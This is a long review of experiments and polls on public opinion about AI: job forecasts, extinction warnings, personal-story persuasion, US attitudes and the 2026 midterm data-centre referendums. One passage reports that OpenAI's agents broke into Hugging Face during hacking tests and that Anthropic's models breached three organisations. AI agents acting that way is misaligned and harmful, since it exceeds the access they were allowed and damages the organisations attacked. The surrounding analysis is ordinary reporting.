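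When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found none of the effects on policy views. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had had major political events to think about. A sample of that size could also miss a small lasting effect. But a single reading clearly did not produce a large, lasting change.

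### Intending to sign and signing

People can express support in a survey without acting on it, so Battiston and colleagues also set up a real public petition on Change.org to match each statement. During the survey, people said which petition they would sign, if any, and the last screen gave them a link to sign it.

Almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did. The study's design may explain part of the drop. The polling company did not allow a link next to the question, so people had to wait until the end of a long survey and then go to another website. Signing also meant publicly putting their names to a political demand. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signers would feel less exposed.

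Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. This assumes that every adult would be shown the petition, as the survey respondents were.

The people who signed were also more moderate than those who only said they would. In the control group, a little over a third of the people willing to sign chose the balanced petition, and about as many chose the pessimistic one. Of the actual signatures, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one.

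Change.org could not show which statement a signer had read, so the experiment measures the statements' effect only on the intention to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements both reduced it, mainly among people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Both statements promised policies as well as describing the future, so perhaps some of these people felt less need to act after reading that a politician was dealing with the matter. But the pessimistic statement also promised policies, and the intention to sign did not fall among people who read it.

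### Why politicians kept quiet

Battiston and colleagues found that party leaders' Facebook posts and election programmes rarely mentioned AI or automation, although most voters wanted politicians to intervene. They offer several reasons. Populist parties look for issues that divide voters sharply, but people who read about AI tended to prefer the balanced petition. Centre-left and centre-right parties could not easily benefit either, because a warning about AI did little to raise support for the redistribution and regulation they usually offer. No party knew which voters to court, because it was so unclear who would gain and who would lose.

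The experiment supports this account only in part. The paper's subtitle is "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", but the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and left willingness to sign about the same. By these measures, a populist party would have lost nothing by campaigning on fear of AI. The statements also increased polarisation among people over 65, people outside work and education, and people in jobs highly exposed to AI, all of whom a party might well want to reach.

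The politician was also fictitious, and people often judge a policy by who proposes it. If a well-known Republican attacked AI companies, some Democrats might view the companies more favorably.

Sophie Borwein and co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2024). They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI. A significant share thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, and people who thought so were more likely to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Because voters' beliefs about AI already split along party lines, the researchers expected that politicians could easily exploit those beliefs.

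Both could be right, because Borwein and her co-authors measured views that people already held, while Battiston and colleagues measured how views changed after people read a short text with no named source. A party can win votes from an existing division without first changing anyone's mind. The silence in 2024 may also have been a matter of timing, since AI became a much more prominent issue in American politics before the 2026 midterm elections.

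### Watching AI work, and using it

Researchers have also tested the effect of showing people what AI can do, rather than giving them a forecast. In unpublished work from 2025, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Piero Stanig and Aina Gallego made videos for particular occupations, each showing a language model performing the task that workers in that occupation did most often. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

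For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three office-style tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

The researchers expected ChatGPT to frighten people. A common theory in political science treats welfare as insurance, which workers want more of when they feel more likely to lose their jobs. By this theory, people who watched ChatGPT do an hour's work in a minute should have become more afraid for their jobs, more hostile to AI and more supportive of the welfare state.

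Only the last of these happened. People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or want the government to limit it. Yet they were more likely to say the government should provide training for everyone who wants it. Their support for jobs and unemployment benefits rose too, but the increase was only marginally significant.

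Haslberger and colleagues think the participants were worried about other people. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful may expect to benefit from it and still see that a less confident colleague might not. This would explain why support for training rose without any rise in personal fear. However, the researchers registered the insurance theory before the experiment but not this explanation, so it needs a new test.

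Support for training rose among men but did not change among women. Participants who had used ChatGPT placed themselves further to the political left, but they were asked about their politics just after the questions on welfare, and may have adjusted their political label to match their earlier answers.

The videos and the ChatGPT tasks seem to have moved opinion on restrictions in different directions. One reason could be that people who asked ChatGPT to do something, such as tidy an email, were still in charge and got credit for the result, while a translator watching a video of a model translating saw it do her main work without her. The samples also differed. Everyone in the British experiment already had a ChatGPT account, though 23% said they never used it and only 30% used it every week. People who had refused to open an account might have been less enthusiastic.

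### Fear and the choice of remedy

Most participants in the British experiment were not afraid for their own jobs. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, asked people about AI and welfare in its 2024 Risks that Matter survey. Respondents who did fear that AI would replace them were more likely to support robot taxes and a universal basic income. They were also more likely to want better unemployment benefits, though this link was weaker, and less likely to support retraining.

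This makes sense if they doubted that there would be a safe job to retrain for. A basic income would pay them whether or not they found one, and a robot tax might delay their need for that income. The fear extended across levels of education, unlike the fear of earlier kinds of automation.

In countries with generous welfare states, by contrast, people who feared AI were less likely to want a given policy expanded, perhaps because they already had more protection. Robot taxes were the exception, remaining popular with fearful workers regardless of how generous their country's welfare state was.

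This survey did not vary people's fear experimentally, so it cannot show that fear caused these preferences. Someone who distrusts employers might both expect to lose her job and want to tax their machines. Most of the American public favoured retraining in the Chicago survey, so the weaker support for it here does not mean it was unpopular. But governments that rely on retraining may find that it appeals least to the people most worried about AI.

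It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the British result. People who feel safe may see training as a sensible way to help others catch up, while people who feel threatened may want a policy that helps them even if they can't catch up.

### Why worry, policy and action change separately

In an earlier series of studies, which Haslberger and colleagues cite, Zhang found that information about automation changed people's factual beliefs about the risk but not their views on policy. Making the information specific to a person's own job did not change those views either. Most people had probably made up their minds about welfare and taxes long before they read anything about AI.

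Support for limits on technology may be easier to influence, because fewer people have a settled opinion on them and the cost seems to fall on companies. In a Spanish experiment by Gallego and co-authors, also cited by Haslberger and colleagues, information about the risks of technology raised support for slowing it down but not for compensating people who lose out. The results for the videos fit this pattern too. But Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not change support for limiting automation, so the pattern may depend on how vividly people picture the threat.

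Responses also depend on how the question is worded. People asked "Should politicians intervene?" can each imagine the intervention they like best. A libertarian thinking of tax cuts and a socialist thinking of public ownership can both say yes, but they would disagree if the survey listed specific policies. This may be why the pessimistic statement raised general demand for intervention much more clearly than support for redistribution. The difference in wording also makes the two large experiments easier to reconcile, because Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies.

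Action is harder still. Suppose 1,000 people read the pessimistic statement and 67 more of them want politicians to intervene as a result. If these 67 sign petitions at the same rate as the whole sample, they add about two signatures:

1,000 × 0.067 × 0.03 ≈ 2

A campaign could do better by finding people who already care and making it easy for them to act. Changing more minds would help much less if so few people act afterward.

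### What these experiments can say about 2026

Menon and Zhang questioned people when GPT-4 was about a year old and, by METR's measure, could complete only tasks that take a person a few minutes. The British experiment was even earlier. By October 2026, the earliest date in Menon and Zhang's forecasts had arrived. People who dismissed a warning about AI in 2024 might take it more seriously after seeing a colleague lose work to AI. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, perceived risk to people's own jobs may rise as companies use more powerful AI, and the winners and losers will become clearer. The insurance theory that failed in 2023 could then start to hold.

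Forecasts would not necessarily have a larger effect in 2026, because by then even people in a control group would have heard a great deal about AI and jobs. If the news had already changed people's minds, reading one more paragraph might have even less effect than it did in 2024, although overall public support for action could be much higher. A small effect in an experiment is therefore compatible with a large change in opinion over time.

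Menon and Zhang's experiment would be easy to repeat with the dates moved forward to 2028, 2032 and 2062. The new version should also ask people whether they believe the forecast. If people who read "2028" now find it credible but want no more help from the government than people who read "2062", disbelief cannot be the main reason that early dates fail to increase support.

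## Experiments on catastrophe warnings and personal stories

Most people can picture losing a job because it has happened to them or to someone they know. They have no such experience to help them picture human extinction, but warnings that AI could cause it have been prominent in public debate since 2023. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornographic images. Others think that learning about one danger from AI makes people worry more about the rest.

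### The dispute over distraction

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this line. Britain's House of Lords also warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

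*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the arithmetic behind many extinction warnings. People who reason this way multiply the size of a loss by its probability. A 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives then counts as losing ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so preventing extinction takes priority however much harm AI does today. Loi and his co-authors add that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that AI companies can warn about future AI without losing money on their current products.

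The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He thinks that explaining one danger of AI seldom makes another seem less frightening, and that most measures against one danger help with the other or leave it unchanged. He accepts that anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also describes an overlap, but concludes that researchers can reduce any extinction risk by working on present problems, so extinction doesn't need to be a global priority.

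Some critics say that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment and so distracts from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. It concedes that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and proposing to regulate themselves.

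### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts differed in content but not in tone.

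In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A dagger marks changes that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

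| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12† |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36† | +0.07† |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42† | +0.11† |

The headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible but did not consistently lower concern about anything else. The one worrying result, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the third experiment did not repeat it. Judging by its reported P-value, the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small fall remains possible but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Mowshowitz goes too far in reading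 the results as showing that extinction warnings clearly raise concern about immediate harms, because the rise in the first experiment was smaller in the third, where it could have been due to chance.

In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is surprising if they took "catastrophe" literally.

### Attention outside the survey

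A person can give every danger a high score on a rating scale, but an editor with one front page or a legislative committee with one free afternoon has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did not study how editors, lawmakers or foundations divide their time and money, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result leaves these questions open. Loi and his co-authors are mostly worried about such institutions, so the experiments have little bearing on their argument. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more cautious claim than the title of her paper.

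Events in late 2023 support both sides of the debate over whether warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers. But President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, announced just before the summit, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly, used to believe the warnings were a distraction. He has since said he was wrong, and that campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, though they seldom cooperate. A proper test would count hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after a surge in coverage of extinction risk.

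### A longer warning

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and severe social harms from AI, and questioned them before and after reading. This "Doomsday" test was a side part of the study. The main part tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found that it had little effect.

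The packet had more effect. Readers became more pessimistic about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change, and the results on loss of human control were inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophe.

The change in views of society is more trustworthy than the drop in faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions may explain some of the drop. If the drop is real, it matters for readiness because people who lose faith in testing may demand stricter tests, or may decide that tests are useless and stop supporting them.

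### The Seismic message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) worry more that extinction warnings fail to move people than that the warnings distract them. They believe that AI could cause extinction and want a public movement that would make governments act. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public concern about AI risk. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

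An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. This format forced people to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

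The test compares messages with each other, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could shift its average. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental-health average, which was about zero without it. Poor wording might have lowered the extinction theme's score too. People's predictions of their own behaviour may also be wrong, since far fewer people signed a petition in the 2024 experiment than had said they would. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

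### Why extinction might be a poor message

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is avoidance of death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs, so they may notice a warning that everyone will die and then reject it.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI can do a one-hour task today and the length of task it can do doubles every four months. In two years it will be able to do a 64-hour task, but someone who expects it to gain one hour every four months would guess seven hours. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many readers.

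The last barrier is that warnings of an AI takeover don't feel personal. People remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives. No one has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement but rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

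All three effects come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly for AI. The evidence on avoidance is mixed, since Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more concerned about catastrophe after reading about it. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also complicates their argument, because it changed both opinion and policy although few viewers had experienced anything like it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many people remembered bombed cities. That is reasonable, but it suggests that a frightening story can work if the audience has some image to attach it to.

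### An evening at Harvard

The highest estimates of extinction risk in these studies came from people who had chosen to attend an evening event on the subject at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

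Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average, calculated from the middle of each band, rose by only about six percentage points because 54 people did not change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

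| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their views most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. Two experts moved down, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke, with 93% agreeing that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About half of the roughly 180 people who came are missing from the matched results, and they may have been less impressed by the talk. Those who stayed answered the same questions minutes after hearing Soares argue for high numbers, and some may have given the answers they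 thought he wanted, even though their responses were anonymous.

There was also no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour of discussion with a sceptic, or after thinking about the question again. If the event had been oversubscribed, the organisers could have drawn lots for seats and surveyed the people who missed out. The survey shows that an interested audience can become more worried in an evening, but not how long the worry lasts or whether a less willing audience would share it.

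### Writing a story about your own life

If distance from everyday life is part of the problem, a story about the reader's own future might help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program for writing such stories. Their two topics were science funding and satellite security, not AI risk.

A participant first fills in a form about their life. The program uses the answers to write an opening in which the event begins to affect them. For example, a specialist's appointment might be 14 months away because the government has cut grants for medical training. The program also predicts what would follow for this person and sketches a plot that the participant doesn't see. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. When they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. Participants accepted 4,068 of the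 23,496 suggestions. They wrote the emotional parts of the stories themselves, and the program added mostly physical detail.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with two other groups. One read a standard story about the same issue, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The science experiment had 1,007 participants and the satellite experiment had 894. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

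| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the standard story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with the standard story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.36 means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the people who read the standard story. The effect on closeness was almost the same for both topics, but the effect on policy was much larger for satellites.

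Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Among participants who knew the subject better, the story had almost no effect on support for funding. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers also changed the policy questions between the experiments, from two questions to seven. If the explanation is right, stories about AI and jobs would probably have worked better in 2022 than in 2026, after years of headlines.

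Personal stories also had a political weakness, because some participants became so absorbed in getting their own appointment that they forgot about science funding as a public issue. Others found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". All the measures came straight after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted.

A similar experiment on climate change was more disappointing. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents a factual report about 2050, an AI-written letter from a stranger living then, or one that seemed to come from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but did not detectably increase support for climate policy or donations to a charity. They also made a good outcome seem less likely. The analysis left out everyone who had not read both a hopeful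 and a gloomy account of the future, and more people dropped out of the letter groups. Those who remained were probably the more willing readers, which makes the lack of a detectable effect on policy support more striking.

Reading a letter is more passive than writing a story, and most Americans already have a view on climate change. Either could explain why the letters had less effect than the satellite stories.

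### Informing or manipulating

The satellite experiment is a good example of persuasion that informs. Several participants learned that they relied on satellites for card payments and navigation. Participants knew the general subject beforehand and wrote the story themselves. A dry report might have contained the same facts without anyone taking them in. On this view, a vivid story corrects a bias, because people give too little weight to dangers they have never experienced.

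One objection to the program is that it would work just as well for a danger that did not exist. Whoever runs it chooses the event and how strongly its suggestions steer participants. The researchers chose the 14-month wait, and several participants doubted that cuts to grants would cause it. Feeling close to a risk is also not evidence of how likely it is. An AI company could use the same program to help people write about a parent whose life its product saves, and a campaign for a ban could have them write about the parent's death. Both stories might move opinion, but readers could not learn from them which outcome was more probable.

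Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling stories of real harm "regardless of how common they may be", even though they know that people judge a danger to be common if an example comes easily to mind. They also advise campaigners who fear extinction to talk about jobs and children, in the hope that the resulting laws will also cover catastrophe.

They can fairly say that the deaths are real and that even a rare harm can justify a law. Safety tests, independent audits and legal liability could protect a teenager from a chatbot and also make a catastrophe less likely, so a parent who supports these measures is not being cheated. They also published their strategy, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots may never read the paper, and may feel used on learning that the organisers were mainly worried about something else. A campaign that lets people believe a rare harm is common misleads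 them, even if every story it tells is true.

One way to judge persuasion is to ask whether it would still work if people knew how it was done. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants received a warning before talking with a language model that would try to change their views, and in one study some also learned the model's motives. The warnings helped protect them against persuasion. If an honest warning makes a persuasive effect disappear, the effect probably depended on people not noticing the method. The test is imperfect because a warning may also make people reject accurate information.

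Checking what people have learned would be more direct. Researchers could ask participants, before and after they write their stories, which everyday services need satellites and how likely experts think an attack is. If support for spending rises and the answers become more accurate, the story has informed participants, but if support rises while their estimates of the danger move further from the experts', it has misled them. The question about likelihood is much harder to score for extinction from AI because experts disagree so widely, and a campaigner who tells a story about it should at least tell the audience about that disagreement.

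## American opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

Polls repeated over several years show how Americans' opinions of AI changed as they tried chatbots, heard about layoffs and, in some towns, learned that a technology company wanted to build nearby. These polls complement experiments, which can show how a single warning changes people's opinions within minutes. By 2026, far more Americans were worried about AI than excited by it, and in November voters in dozens of towns could act on a related complaint.

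### Concern since 2021

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. Concern among younger adults kept growing, from 31% in 2021 to 55%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

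Other polls show a different trend. In July 2026, Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Semafor notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that. Quinnipiac University found a steeper rise, with 55% of Americans in March expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*).

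Some of this disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. A person can feel uneasy about AI and still think it has done more good than harm so far. Pew also offers a middle answer, which 37% chose. Gallup asked about AI's present effects and Quinnipiac about its future effects, so someone who likes today's chatbots but dreads next year's might answer Quinnipiac more negatively. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion had worsened over the year before their polls, but in Pew's figures the recent change is clear only among young people.

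Poll results are much more consistent on jobs. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac found 70% and Gallup nearly 80%, although each asked the question differently.

Americans are also unusually worried about AI by international standards. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries and 16% in South Korea. South Koreans are familiar with new technology, so exposure to it cannot fully explain the difference.

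### Slower, but not stopped

People tend to expect AI to be worse for other workers than for themselves. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, more workers thought AI would make their own job easier than harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Both could be true, because an accountant who finishes her reports two hours early has an easier week, but a firm with 20 such accountants may not replace the next one who leaves. People also know their own job from experience but learn about the national job market mostly from the news. Similarly, in the British experiment of 2023, people who tried ChatGPT became no more afraid for their own jobs but more supportive of training for everyone.

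The Quinnipiac result is a reason not to apply this too widely. More than half of Americans expected AI to harm their own daily lives, which include their children's schooling as well as their jobs, and nearly two-thirds thought AI would make education worse.

Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. But most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Slowing AI development is a natural compromise for someone who holds all these views, but it conflicts with staying ahead of China unless China slows down too.

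In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. This suggests that many people who want to win the race would put other things first, though the two polls did not ask the same question.

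About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but neither party had much advantage on the issue, and about four in ten trusted neither.

### The summer's security incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

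The timing and wording of the polls make it very hard to estimate how much these events changed public opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Poll or event | What the pollsters asked |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Quinnipiac | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? |
| 22–28 June | Pew | Are you more concerned or more excited? |
| July | Attack on Hugging Face; Anthropic's disclosure | |
| 12 September | Amodei's call to control the pace | |
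| 16–18 September | CBS News and YouGov | Should AI development slow down or stop? |
| October | AP and NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? |

The 64% who said "too fast" in October cannot be compared with the 52% who were "more concerned" in June, because the questions were different. Someone who was equally concerned and excited in June might also have said "too fast" if asked then. A majority was already worried before July, so the incidents cannot have created the public's worry, though they may have deepened it or drawn more attention to the danger of losing control.

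Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could put its June question to the same people again. Even then, any change in their answers might come from electricity bills or campaign advertising rather than the attack. A better test would use a poll that was already under way on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If the pollster reached similar people in the days just before and just after, little except the news would differ between the two sets of interviews.

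In an interview with the Associated Press, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the killer robots of the film *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### How data centres became a target

A voter in Ohio can do almost nothing about how a company in San Francisco trains its next AI model, but can try to stop the company from building a data centre nearby. Data centres house the computers on which AI runs, and they need land, electricity, water and usually a permit from local officials. Residents can speak at the hearing, vote out the officials who approve the project and, in some places, collect enough signatures to force a public vote.

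Two years before the midterms, few Americans had heard of data centres, according to Associated Press' *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026). In 2026 five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on data centres in the United States. Developers looking for large sites moved into farming country, where conservative ranchers worried about water and farmland. This put the ranchers on the same side as environmental groups. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the wells for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex. A water lawyer from a family of pecan farmers ran for the county commission there as a Republican.

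Electricity bills were already an issue in Georgia in November 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates the state's electric utility. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, told WIRED that voters raised affordability most often, followed closely by data centres (*New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025). The article also cites Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, which counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed by local opposition between March and June 2025, up from $64 billion in roughly the previous ten months. Some of the increase reflects the larger number of projects to oppose.

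In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, chose by about two to one to restrict future data centres. It was the first referendum of its kind, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

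In the 2024 experiment, reading a politician's statement about AI did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Campaigners against data centres may have done better because they opposed a specific local project, and voters in Port Washington knew what it was and where it would go.

### The November ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the final count in The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters there rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects such as data centres.

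Other published totals differ, mostly because of what they include, but the margin hardly depends on which total is used. The website Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures on ballots in 2026. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that 47 of them had results by 4 November and that 46 of those favoured limits. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, tracked 47 referendums in 12 states.

The measures were less drastic than many headlines suggested. Many, especially in the Midwest, capped the electricity a new data centre could draw, typically at 25 megawatts, enough for an ordinary one but not for the enormous campuses built for AI. Others paused approvals for 180 days or required officials to get public consent. Some places banned data centres outright, including the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, where more than three-quarters of voters were in favour. A measure in Kansas imposed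 a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Of about 266,000 votes cast on these measures, 77% were for restrictions, as Slade, Stockton and colleagues calculated for More Perfect Union, a media group that campaigns against large technology companies. These voters were a small share of the electorate, since more than 100 million Americans voted in each of the two previous midterms. Their towns were also atypical, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and so came from places where opponents had already organised.

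National polls, which are a better guide to opinion elsewhere, also found clear opposition. In both Quinnipiac's March poll and an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building data centres in their community. In November, about three-quarters of voters did, according to the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. The increase may only reflect differences between voters and other adults.

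It is unclear how much construction the new rules will prevent. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Data Center Watch found far more disruption, but it counted all local opposition, including lawsuits and protests, not just formal bans.

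### The main races and the money

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections. They secured at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races still open in late November, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They led the national House vote 56% to 42%. They had flipped 47 Republican-held seats, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026).

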